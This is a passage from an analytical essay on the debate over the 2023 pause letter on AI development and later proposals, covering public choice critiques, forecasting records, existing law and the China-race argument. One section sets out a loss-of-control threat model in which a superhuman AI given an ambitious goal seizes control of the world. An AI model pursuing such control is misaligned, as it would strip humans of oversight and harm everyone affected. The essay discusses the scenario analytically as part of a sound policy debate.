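Robin Hanson reached the same conclusion from the second step alone. According to Mowshowitz, he observed that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". On that view, advocates of a pause should either admit that they want an indefinite one or stop promising to guarantee safety.

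Considerable historical evidence supports the third step. Mowshowitz saw the same approach in the letter as in the rules of the FDA, which approves American medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he expected the burden on AI developers to be even heavier. But officials can move quickly when delay visibly harms people. The FDA authorised the first Covid vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

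The fourth step is the weakest. Public choice economists usually expect small, rich, well-organised groups to beat large, scattered ones. FLI's pause would have burdened a few very rich companies and their investors and suppliers, nearly all of whom would have wanted it to end. Their lobbying is a better reason to expect a pause to end too early than to last for ever.

### Barnett's precedents

Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that society might extend a pause by default. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought governments could cause this by writing an indefinite pause into law, extending a pause they had meant to be short, or regulating so strictly that the effect was the same as a ban. He compared the last case to nuclear energy in the United States, where building a new plant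 is legal but capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

His example of an extended pause is Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy. It became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country, and the last three shut down on 15 April 2023, while people were still arguing about FLI's letter. The example is a little less striking given that Germany had passed a law to abandon nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium revived an old policy that already had a large movement behind it.

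Barnett also lists moratoriums that ended quickly, including those on recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014, which suggests that temporary measures do not always become permanent. The precedents in the footnote to FLI's letter are less helpful to its case, because only one of the four, gain-of-function research, is a clear example of a pause that ended. Most countries that restricted human cloning and changes to the germline have never lifted the restrictions, and people generally regard eugenics as abandoned rather than paused.

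In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used a better example, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists replaced a halt to some of their own experiments with bans on certain kinds and safety rules for the rest. FLI credits the conference with huge progress in biotechnology afterwards. The halt ended partly because the scientists who had imposed it wanted to go back to work, and partly because they wrote conditions that a careful laboratory could meet. The AI companies would certainly have wanted to resume work too, but it is much less clear that they could have met FLI's conditions.

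Barnett gave two more reasons why a long AI pause might prolong itself. Hardware overhang would make ending the pause more frightening each year. People with other aims, such as protecting jobs, might also take over the pause. Yet he doubted that anyone could keep a pause going for more than a few decades without something like a global police state. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and researchers keep finding methods that need less of it. He therefore feared a pause that would last long enough to do serious damage and then probably fail. No government has imposed a pause since he wrote, so his estimate has not really been tested.

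### What the defenders replied

Mowshowitz thought it absurd for Cowen's post to expect a two-page letter to analyse the political economy of every later step. He compared this to refusing a ceasefire until both sides have settled their future trade agreement. He also answered the question of how long the regulation would take by arguing that, if it takes a long time, people need to start before the danger is obvious.

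Mowshowitz's most direct answer was that the first step was not a government programme, so the saying about temporary measures in politics did not apply to it. This overlooked the government moratorium FLI wanted as a fallback. But in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, written in October 2025, he called the letter "absolutely, 100%" a call for widespread prior restraint on new frontier models, which would require developers to get permission before they build. He also said he had been wrong to welcome the letter, because opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who worried about future AI systems.

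The Future of Life Institute's brief answered more fully Cowen's complaint that the letter lacked workable recommendations. The institute wanted governments to require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of compute, to have accredited outside auditors certify high-risk systems before they go on the market, and to set aside at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory for safety. It admitted that six months might not be enough for all this but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations.

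AI development would have resumed after the pause, and regulators would have fallen behind again unless they had learnt to work faster. FLI wanted independent experts to audit the safety protocols, but it did not explain who would choose the experts or what would happen if they disagreed, which was the issue that mattered most to the public choice critics. Experts on AI risk disagreed widely in 2023. In a later online exchange, a commenter who claimed to speak at least partly for FLI echoed Hanson's criticism, writing that the pause should last until developers could show outside organisations that it was safe to go on, and that this might be impossible.

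Defenders of the pause had a stronger argument when they questioned trial and error. The method works only if people survive their errors and can correct them. Engineers could learn from early aircraft crashes by studying the wreckage, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI system that caused human extinction. Some lesser errors are also hard to reverse. After Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the internet in March 2023, anyone could copy it, and no company or regulator could take back every copy.

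This reply depends on the strength of the case for an irreversible disaster, which many of the letter's opponents rejected as the latest in a long line of failed prophecies. Even people who accept the danger may think that mistakes with weaker systems are the best preparation for stronger ones. If so, a pause would also delay that learning.

### Aaronson's four questions

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, belonged to neither camp. He thought the case for extreme caution was far from absurd and could imagine supporting a pause in slightly different circumstances. But in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he first put four questions to the signatories. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky's position could answer all of them, though he did not share it, and Mowshowitz gave his own answers.

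| Aaronson's question | Answer he granted to Yudkowsky | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would your reasoning also have stopped the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet? | No, because AI could become to us what we are to orangutans | No, though the letter's talk of near-term harms makes it look that way |
| Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? | It is far too short but better than nothing | It is long enough to be useful and short enough for people to accept |
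| When would we know that it was safe to resume? | When we can explain mathematically why our AIs won't do anything bad | When very robust checks show acceptably little existential risk |
| Were you ridiculing GPT as stupid until last week? | No, GPT-4 is impressive, and therefore terrifying | No, he is impressed by GPT-4 and worried about what comes next |

The third question is what would end a pause, and neither answer would satisfy a libertarian. Yudkowsky's test is clear, but perhaps nobody will ever pass it. Developers might well pass Mowshowitz's test, but somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable, which again raises the problem of an official who is blamed for accidents but not for delay.

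Aaronson aimed the first question at signatories who doubted an AI apocalypse and worried mainly about misuse. He thought that, to be consistent, they should also say Europe should have paused the printing press to avoid its religious wars. This is a fair challenge to the letter's concerns about propaganda and jobs, but it does not address the concern about losing control.

Aaronson wrote that a single major human tragedy caused by generative AI might persuade him to support a pause, which is close to saying that a pause should wait until someone shows harm. In the comments, Alexis Hunt objected that AI would cause few tragedies that anyone could properly attribute to it, but "a lot of statistics", meaning damage spread thinly over many people.

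Hunt would have chosen eighteen months instead of six, reasoning that governments would miss a short deadline and have to extend it, and that little would then prevent another extension. If so, FLI increased the risk of a permanent pause by asking for such a brief one. Henry Kautz called it wishful thinking that a government moratorium would stay limited to six months or to language models, and expected it to lead to years of defunding for AI research in America and Europe.

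### Leaving it to existing law

Brent Orrell, Thierer and Chris Meserole argued in *Stop the AI Pause* that, without a pause or a new regulator, governments can probably manage most uses of AI under existing laws. Civil rights law covers a hiring program that discriminates, and consumer protection law covers a company that misleads its customers. Agencies can recall defective products, sector regulators can deal with AI in their own fields, and courts can develop the common law as cases reach them. The three were willing to add new tools for "actual, rather than anticipated, problems".

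Bloomberg Opinion took much the same view. Its editors wanted governments to pay for research into AI risks and publish good practice, and they praised the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. FLI's brief points out that this framework is voluntary and lets an organisation "accept" a risk that other people will bear.

The two sides were closer on liability. FLI wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It argued that existing law leaves too much doubt about whether the developer, the company that deploys a system or the user should pay. Someone who prefers courts to regulators could easily accept this, since it strengthens the courts' remedy without requiring permission in advance. But a lawsuit can recover no more than the defendant owns, and nobody could sue after human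 extinction. Existing law suits the harms that Orrell, Thierer and Meserole had in mind much better than those Yudkowsky feared.

Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor in chief of Reason, made a more general case against a new agency. At a hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses had proposed the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models, and Sam Altman called the nuclear regulator "a great analogy". Barnett used the nuclear industry to show how regulation can amount to a ban. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, replied that if the best technologists cannot tell where AI is going, politicians will not do better. She is probably right about the politicians, but her argument does not show that going ahead is safe, because by her account the people building the systems don't know where AI is going either.

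People can also believe the danger is real and still prefer to wait for harm before government acts. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and regards the use of AI in bioweapons research as a real threat. He favors waiting because he thinks democracies work by people having an impulse and government responding to it. He told Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

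### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

No pause had taken effect when the six months ran out, and the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) set out what FLI and its signatories wanted next. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 and much shorter than the 2023 letter, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build such AI safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time FLI published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, whose title rounds the number up.

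This time the request had an explicit exit condition but no end date. Cowen could say that FLI's request had grown from six months to an indefinite ban, just as he had warned. That is true of what FLI asks for, but it didn't happen through officials extending a temporary rule, because there had never been one. The new request is also narrower, since it covers only superintelligence.

For a libertarian, requiring public buy-in is worse than requiring scientific consensus. Consensus is at least evidence of safety, whereas a majority might reject a system that every expert thought safe. In a poll FLI published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, in FLI's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), denied that the proposal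 was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits unless developers can never meet the conditions, in which case the proposal is a ban.

Some of the replies repeated the arguments of 2023. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) dismissed the statement as another futile attempt to halt technological progress. Ball objected to the words "until proven safe". He said he would have kept quiet if the text had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he could not see how existing research could proceed in practice under a rule that required proof of safety. He also feared that enforcing the rule would take a global body with dangerous powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, was surprised by the objection because he supposed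 that the drafters had added the clause as a concession to people like Ball.

In Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent as a first step, with detailed plans to follow. Max Tegmark compared the statement to the demand for a ban on child labour, which he said people were right to make before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz signed the statement, but he does not think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, because not building superintelligence also has large downsides. One of the statement's supporters had therefore given up the standard that Bloomberg's editors attacked in 2023, but he had not said who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

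Ball and Tegmark later continued the argument in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, in which Ball opposed any such ban.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A fixed date partly answers the fear that a pause would become permanent, since it does not depend on an official's judgement. But 2040 may arrive before anyone has learnt to control such a system, and people who were still afraid would then ask for more time.

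### A moratorium on regulation

Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, asked Congress to pause certain new rules for AI. Under his "learning period moratorium", neither Congress nor the states could add such rules for a limited time, though existing law would still apply. He was worried about the number of new state laws, as legislators across the United States had introduced more than 900 bills on AI in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He would have preferred a single federal policy that overrode state rules, but thought it might be too hard to agree on.

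His proposal reverses the burden of proof, because legislators who wanted a new rule would have to wait while developers carried on. Thierer's reasons still resemble FLI's. FLI wanted to pause the technology so that lawmakers could catch up, while Thierer wanted to pause lawmaking so that smaller companies could grow and everyone could find out which problems deserve regulation. Aaronson's third question also applies to Thierer, who gave no test for when legislators would have learnt enough to start again.

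Thierer's precedents did not suggest that his moratorium would be temporary either. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The other precedent, a 2004 law, restrains federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight until 2028. Cowen's saying about the temporary seems to apply to restrictions on government too, though a libertarian may welcome that.

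Congress took up a version of the idea within weeks. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. The ban was longer than what most people would call a learning period, but narrower than Thierer's plan because it left Congress free to regulate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, according to the Future of Life Institute, California adopted a law that requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents. Such a law lets the public learn about risks before a disaster without requiring developers to prove a model safe before they build it.

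Thierer lists the law against unfair and deceptive business practices among the existing remedies that his moratorium would have left in place. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces that law and can demand documents and testimony from companies.

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole were therefore right that an agency could investigate AI companies without a new law or regulator. But such investigations usually start after something has gone wrong. Existing law may also be harsher on developers than its free-market supporters hoped, because a general rule against unfair practices does not specify beforehand how safe a model has to be.

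## Whether anyone could foresee the danger

People who want government to wait for harm before acting usually doubt that anyone can identify the harm in advance. Tyler Cowen stated that doubt in its most general form in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, an essay that The Free Press reprinted. Ronald Bailey made the narrower objection that people who predict catastrophe have a long record of being wrong. Both men thought such fears were a poor reason to stop training AI models, though their arguments are less compatible than their conclusions.

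### Cowen's agnosticism

Cowen began by saying that most Americans of recent generations have been lucky, because the United States has dominated much of the world and kept them physically safe, while technology has not changed life radically. He called this living in a bubble "outside of history". He expected AI to change life radically, and he thought that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance.

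Cowen started from the premise that nobody can predict what a radical technology will do in the long run, though he allowed that people can predict short-term effects imperfectly. When Gutenberg began printing, no one had any real idea of the consequences. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped bring on Europe's wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thought that anyone replaying history would still choose the press "in a heartbeat". An early critic of fire could likewise have said, truthfully, that it would burn down homes and kill people, yet in his view humanity did well to use it.

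He used the printing press and fire to argue both that people could not foresee the effects and that the effects were good on balance. The second point does not follow from the first, because a technology could be just as unpredictable as printing and turn out badly.

Cowen argued that every specific scenario for AI, including human extinction, is unlikely because nobody can see that far ahead. He recommended "radical agnosticism" instead of debating the pessimists on their own terms. His position assumes radical uncertainty, which is uncertainty so deep that nobody can usefully put probabilities on the outcomes. He also argued that clever people talk themselves into despair because a story in which everything ends sounds better the longer they argue. That story is short and easy to tell, since it is easier to destroy than to create. A story in which society adapts has many parts, most of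 which nobody can describe beforehand.

At that point, Cowen wrote, "your inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over. He did not explain the reference. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can collect it, and that their separate decisions can produce an order nobody designed. On that view, a person's inability to see how society would cope with AI mainly reflects the limits of that person's imagination. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is shaped by the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow.

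Neither Hayek nor Popper fully supports Cowen. Hayek thought economists could often predict general patterns even when they could not predict details, and many warnings about AI are about a general pattern. Popper wanted reformers to take small steps so that they could notice their mistakes and undo them. That advice suits most software, but it is harder to follow with a machine that people might be unable to switch off.

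Cowen expected readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option. He argued that the old stability would end with or without AI, and the question was whether "we at least get something for our trouble". AI offered cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and, he hoped, a longer period of American leadership, so he concluded that "we should take the plunge". He did not oppose safety research, and had funded some alignment work through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

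Cowen was not consistently agnostic, however. In the same essay he wrote that the good from AI's disruption would considerably outweigh the bad. That is a medium- or long-term forecast, and he said a few paragraphs later that nobody is good at making such forecasts.

### Bailey's failed prophecies

In his March article for Reason, Bailey complained that FLI's standard of proof required nearly perfect foresight, and that humans are terrible at it, "especially apocalyptic foresight". He listed failed predictions of catastrophe in a second article, *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). The philosopher Bertrand Russell told Playboy in 1963 that humanity might well be extinct by the end of the century, and put the odds at about three to one against survival. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, head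 of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that three quarters of all animal species would be gone before 2000. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell warned that a peak in oil production would bring war, starvation and possibly human extinction.

The last example is doubtful. In his March article, Bailey treats 2006 as the year oil failed to peak, but in his second article he says Campbell expected the peak around 2022. If the second date is right, Bailey declared the forecast a failure only about a year after the predicted peak.

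Cowen treats long-range forecasts as random and therefore useless. Bailey thinks forecasts of doom consistently overstate the danger, so they are still useful because readers can correct for the error. If Bailey is right, we can infer from the record of past prophecies that AI is probably less dangerous than the pessimists say, whereas if Cowen is right, we can infer very little about AI from that record in either direction.

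Cowen's and Bailey's arguments overlap. Cowen's explanation of why stories of destruction persuade people would also explain why predictions of doom tend to be too high. Bailey, too, listed optimistic forecasts that had not come true by 2023, such as colonies on the Moon, nuclear power supplying most of the world's electricity, and ten million driverless cars on American roads.

Bailey's list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. If the people on each of a thousand planets were warned once that they were about to die out, the surviving historians would all report that such warnings had always been false. They would report this whether the warnings were correct on 300 planets or on none, so a historian with only that record could not tell which was the case.

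Some people think survival is still evidence. By Russell's odds, the world of 1963 had one chance in four of reaching 2000 intact. Without any danger it would have been certain to, so survival favours the no-danger view by four to one. Others reply that people can only ever observe their own survival, so they can learn nothing from it. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Disasters that leave survivors, such as famines and extinctions of other species, are a better test, so the selection problem does not excuse Ehrlich's or Ripley's failed predictions. But Bailey picked his examples because they had failed, and a fair count would also include the warnings that came true.

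### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander answered Cowen within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), where MR stands for Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander wrote that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long coming towards Earth, people would have no idea what was going to happen, and that would not reassure them.

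He could not work out what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three.

Perhaps Cowen meant that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so without strong evidence we should assume AI won't either. Alexander replied that the answer depends on what we count. He wrote that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed off humanity. But by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and wiped it out every time. This second count is doubtful, since some of those species probably evolved into their successors. Even so, choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, and Cowen had not given one.

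Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists or traders looking for uranium, and with a hundred such stories, the deadly one seems to have a 1% chance. Alexander pointed out that anyone could lower the figure further by inventing more stories. The stories are not equally likely, and some are far more specific than others.

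The third version holds that we should assume the chance is zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compared this to the doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread. (This is one of the correct warnings missing from Bailey's list.)

Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33% and asked for Cowen's figure, since "distant possibility" could mean almost anything. He added that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same weakness as counting alien stories. Someone who knows nothing would give extinction a probability of one half if they divided the future into "extinction" and "no extinction", but one third if they divided it into extinction, decline and prosperity. Total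 uncertainty therefore doesn't determine a probability, which is partly why Cowen refused to give one.

A defender of Cowen could also complain that Alexander misstated the argument. Alexander quoted the essay at length, but between the passage about distant possibilities and the sentence about taking the plunge, he left out the paragraphs where Cowen raises the example of the plane and says that stability is ending anyway. He also left out Cowen's support for work on alignment. Cowen argued that we know nothing whichever way we go and should therefore choose the way that offers some benefits, not that we will be fine because we know nothing. Alexander's criticism still applies to the step where Cowen moves from "no one can foresee those futures" to calling extinction a distant possibility, since nobody can say how distant a possibility is without some ability to foresee the future.

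### Whether to board the plane

Suppose you are standing beside a plane and know nothing about its maker, pilot or history. With nothing else to go on, you treat a crash and a safe landing as equally likely. Whether you should board depends on what will happen to you if you don't. The table uses invented numbers to show your chance of surviving in five situations.

| Situation | Board now | Stay or wait |
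|---|---|---|
| The airfield is safe | 50% | 100% |
| A volcano has a 90% chance of erupting, which would kill everyone who stays | 50% | 10% |
| Mechanics can cut the risk of a crash to 20%, with a 1% chance that the volcano erupts while they work | 50% | 79% |
| The same mechanics, with a 40% chance of an eruption while they work | 50% | 48% |
| The mechanics learn nothing, with a 1% chance of an eruption while they work | 50% | 49.5% |

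Alexander's reply applies if society can safely stay as it is, but Cowen thinks staying put is dangerous. If he is right that it is also impossible, radical uncertainty about AI is no longer a decisive reason to reject it.

But Cowen has to say how dangerous a world without advanced AI would be, and that requires a forecast. The end of American dominance might bring wars and disorder, but nearly everyone who ever lived did so in what Cowen calls "moving" history, and humanity survived it. Cowen could answer that the dangers of a world without advanced AI are just as unknowable as those of a world with it, so they cancel out and the benefits should decide the matter. This is probably the best version of his case, but it requires treating ordinary historical turmoil and the arrival of a superior intelligence as equally unknowable.

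The rows with mechanics add a choice that Cowen did not discuss, and that Zvi Mowshowitz preferred in his *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Mowshowitz agreed that stasis could not last, and he had no hope of stopping GPT-5. But if someone told him that everybody on Earth would have to board such a plane eventually, he wrote, he would "probably get to work on airplane safety". In the table, waiting for the mechanics is better if the chance of an eruption while they work is below 37.5%. If the mechanics learn nothing, any delay is a loss. The example therefore raises the same practical dispute about what researchers could have learnt in six months without a larger model.

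### A pattern or a scenario

Mowshowitz, who shares most of Cowen's outlook, went through Cowen's essay almost line by line. He wants more growth and less regulation, and thinks that even the technologies people have suppressed were mostly good. He wrote that he would nearly always side with Cowen if the argument were about a tool without intelligence of its own.

He did not accept that Americans had been living outside history. In his own lifetime they had gone from rotary telephones to spending most of the day online, and Covid had changed daily life faster than any other event he could think of. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) called Cowen's essay very good but raised the same objection, writing that radical technological change had been under way for over a decade. If they are right, AI is arriving during a period of rapid change that people have mostly coped with. That weakens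 Cowen's claim that a long calm is ending, though it is also somewhat reassuring about how well people adapt.

Mowshowitz also thought broad predictions were easier than Cowen allowed. A thoughtful observer of the first fires might have guessed that humans would increasingly master nature and dominate the other animals. In the Greek myth of Prometheus, as Mowshowitz learnt it, the gods forbid humans to have fire for roughly that reason. Early in the industrial revolution, someone could have predicted that the countries that mastered industry would dominate those that did not. Both predictions would have been correct, though they lack dates and details.

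Mowshowitz's own warning about AI has the same form. Developers build a system that is more intelligent than people, works faster and can copy itself. Somebody gives it an ambitious goal. More control over the world helps with most such goals, so the system takes control if it can. It then uses the world for its own purposes, and people lose whatever they valued that does not serve those purposes. Mowshowitz thinks this warning needs no "complex detailed prediction". He considers this the normal result unless something goes very right, because only a small share of the possible outcomes are good.

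Cowen would call that a specific scenario, and a sceptic can question each step. Developers might learn to build systems that accept correction, or many AI systems might keep one another in check. As with the alien stories, the disagreement is about how to divide up the future. An agnostic should think losing control is unlikely if it is one narrow story among thousands, but likely if thousands of different stories all end that way. Appealing to radical uncertainty cannot settle which description is right, so somebody has to examine how the systems work, though Cowen advised against getting drawn into that.

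One commenter under Mowshowitz's post argued that an engineer can say a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody in 1940 could have foreseen what nuclear energy would do to world politics. Another noted that real radical uncertainty should make pessimists more hopeful and optimists more worried. Cowen applied the uncertainty argument mostly to the pessimists.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

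No one can yet check forecasts about the long-term effects of AI, but people have checked many short-term ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

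The largest surprises were in mathematics. Todd had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. The score was 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

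Some of this supports Cowen. If the best forecasters in the world missed by that much over 18 months, nobody should have much confidence in a forecast for 2050. But nearly all the mistakes were in the same direction, and people who simply assumed that the recent trend would continue did fairly well. Even *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, was not far off. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They put real progress at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70–90%. Still, 18 months is a short period, and Cowen had already conceded that people can predict something in the short term.

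The results are mixed for Bailey. His examples of Moon colonies and driverless cars suggest that technology usually arrives later than people expect, but AI has arrived sooner. His main claim was about doom, though, and none of the results Todd reports concerns a catastrophe. Most of the calmer forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

In September 2026, the journalist Matthew Yglesias noted that the case for fearing AI combines two claims, that AI will become enormously more capable and that this has a real chance of leading to human extinction. Todd's scores support people who believed the first claim, but they aren't evidence for the second, because a forecaster can correctly predict how quickly AI improves and still be wrong about what it will do.

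The survey that gave the 2054 estimate also asked about extinction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of its 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The figure shows, as he argues, that experts outside the companies are worried too. It is a much weaker measure of the danger itself, because the same group's estimate for mathematics was apparently off by nearly three decades. That error does not show whether 10% is too high or too low.

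Better forecasters may not solve this problem soon. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. A decision about a pause depends on how much the pause would change the chance of disaster, which is a conditional question.

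### Cowen signs a statement

In May, two months after his essay, Cowen discussed AI on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to a summary he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he said that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case and were too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that was far from certain. This is a more ordinary position than the one he took in March, when he thought it a mistake to argue with the pessimists on their own terms. But if no one can foresee such futures, it is unclear what argument could have satisfied him.

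In July 2026 Cowen signed a call to action on AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, which was signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) listed Cowen among the signatories, and two days later their number was approaching 2,000. The signatories argue that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. They list large-scale job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the gains. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing humans.

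Cowen had not changed sides. The statement does not ask for a pause or mention extinction, and he had already written in 2023 that AI would transform society. In an interview quoted on the Book Haven, a Stanford blog, he said that he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Cowen was challenging people who feared AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias answered that their investment advice had mostly been to buy, and that buying Nvidia shares on it had paid off well. Investors can profit from expecting powerful AI, but share prices are a poor test of whether it will kill everyone, because no investor would survive to profit from being right.

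Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with Cowen's essay, because people can't steer a technology without some idea of where it is going and where they would like it to go instead. The organisers also drew the opposite lesson from uncertainty. One of them, Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

Market-minded critics answered the statement with arguments that Cowen and Bailey had used against the pause. On a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane objected that the signatories admitted they didn't understand what AI would do and wanted to steer it anyway. Like Bailey, he listed earlier scares, including overpopulation and dwindling resources, and said that a new one comes along every five years. He said early aeroplanes were dangerous too, and no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. Cochrane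 wanted to see a market failure before any regulation, and he found no sign of one in an American labour market with 4.1% unemployment.

Writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, Mani Basharzad was surprised that free-market economists such as Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, who write Marginal Revolution together, would call for immediate intervention on so little evidence. In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Basharzad (2026) would do nothing until there was clear evidence of widespread economic harm. Noah Smith, who is much less hostile to government, also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) wanted to know exactly what actions the statement called for. Its vagueness may help to explain how Cowen and Paul Krugman could both sign it.

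Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology and work with one of the organisers for 15 years, also refused to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) objected to what he called upstream governance, which means building controls before anyone knows what the effects will be. He wondered how many signatories of the 2023 pause letter still thought the pause would have been a good idea. His edited version of the statement called for building the ability "to respond quickly and effectively" to problems as they appear.

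One of McAfee's readers replied that this assumes institutions can still catch up with a system that moves faster than they can legislate. Another pointed out that in well over a decade Congress had done nothing about the harm social media does to children. Libertarians often cite such failures as a reason to keep Congress away from AI, but they are also a reason to doubt that Congress would respond in time if everyone waited for the damage to appear.

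## Whether a pause would hand an advantage to China

A person could accept every warning about AI and still oppose the pause, if its likely result was that China built the dangerous systems first. Tyler Cowen had listed a longer period of American leadership among the reasons to go ahead, and Marc Andreessen returned to the rivalry in his June manifesto. Unlike the argument from failed prophecies, this one doesn't require the danger to be small. It has four premises:

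1. China would not stop. Its developers would go on training larger models while American ones waited.
2. Six months would materially narrow the American lead.
3. Leadership decides how people use AI, because the country with the best systems gains military strength and sets the standards that others follow.
4. No agreement was available that would have bound China too.

China's refusal to stop would, by itself, be a reason to negotiate. It would be a reason to carry on only if negotiation could not work, so the argument depends on the premise that an agreement was out of reach. It also assumes that falling behind China would be worse than whatever a pause might have prevented, a comparison that critics of the pause seldom made openly.

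### Ackman, Schmidt and the Soviet example

Bill Ackman made the argument most bluntly in the tweet that Fox Business reported. He wrote that shutting down AI development for six months would give "the bad guys" six more months to catch up, and that America's enemies were working hard on their own OpenAI. He compared this to the Second World War, when he thought America would have been wrong to hold up the Manhattan Project and give Nazi Germany time to close the gap. He didn't name China, and FLI had not asked anyone to shut down all AI development.

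The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that a short delay loses a race, though it is a fair comparison for how the choice looked in 1942, when American scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb. By the middle of that year, Germany had largely given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and late in 1944 American investigators learnt that it was nowhere near having one. The Soviet Union did catch up, but its first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had stolen.

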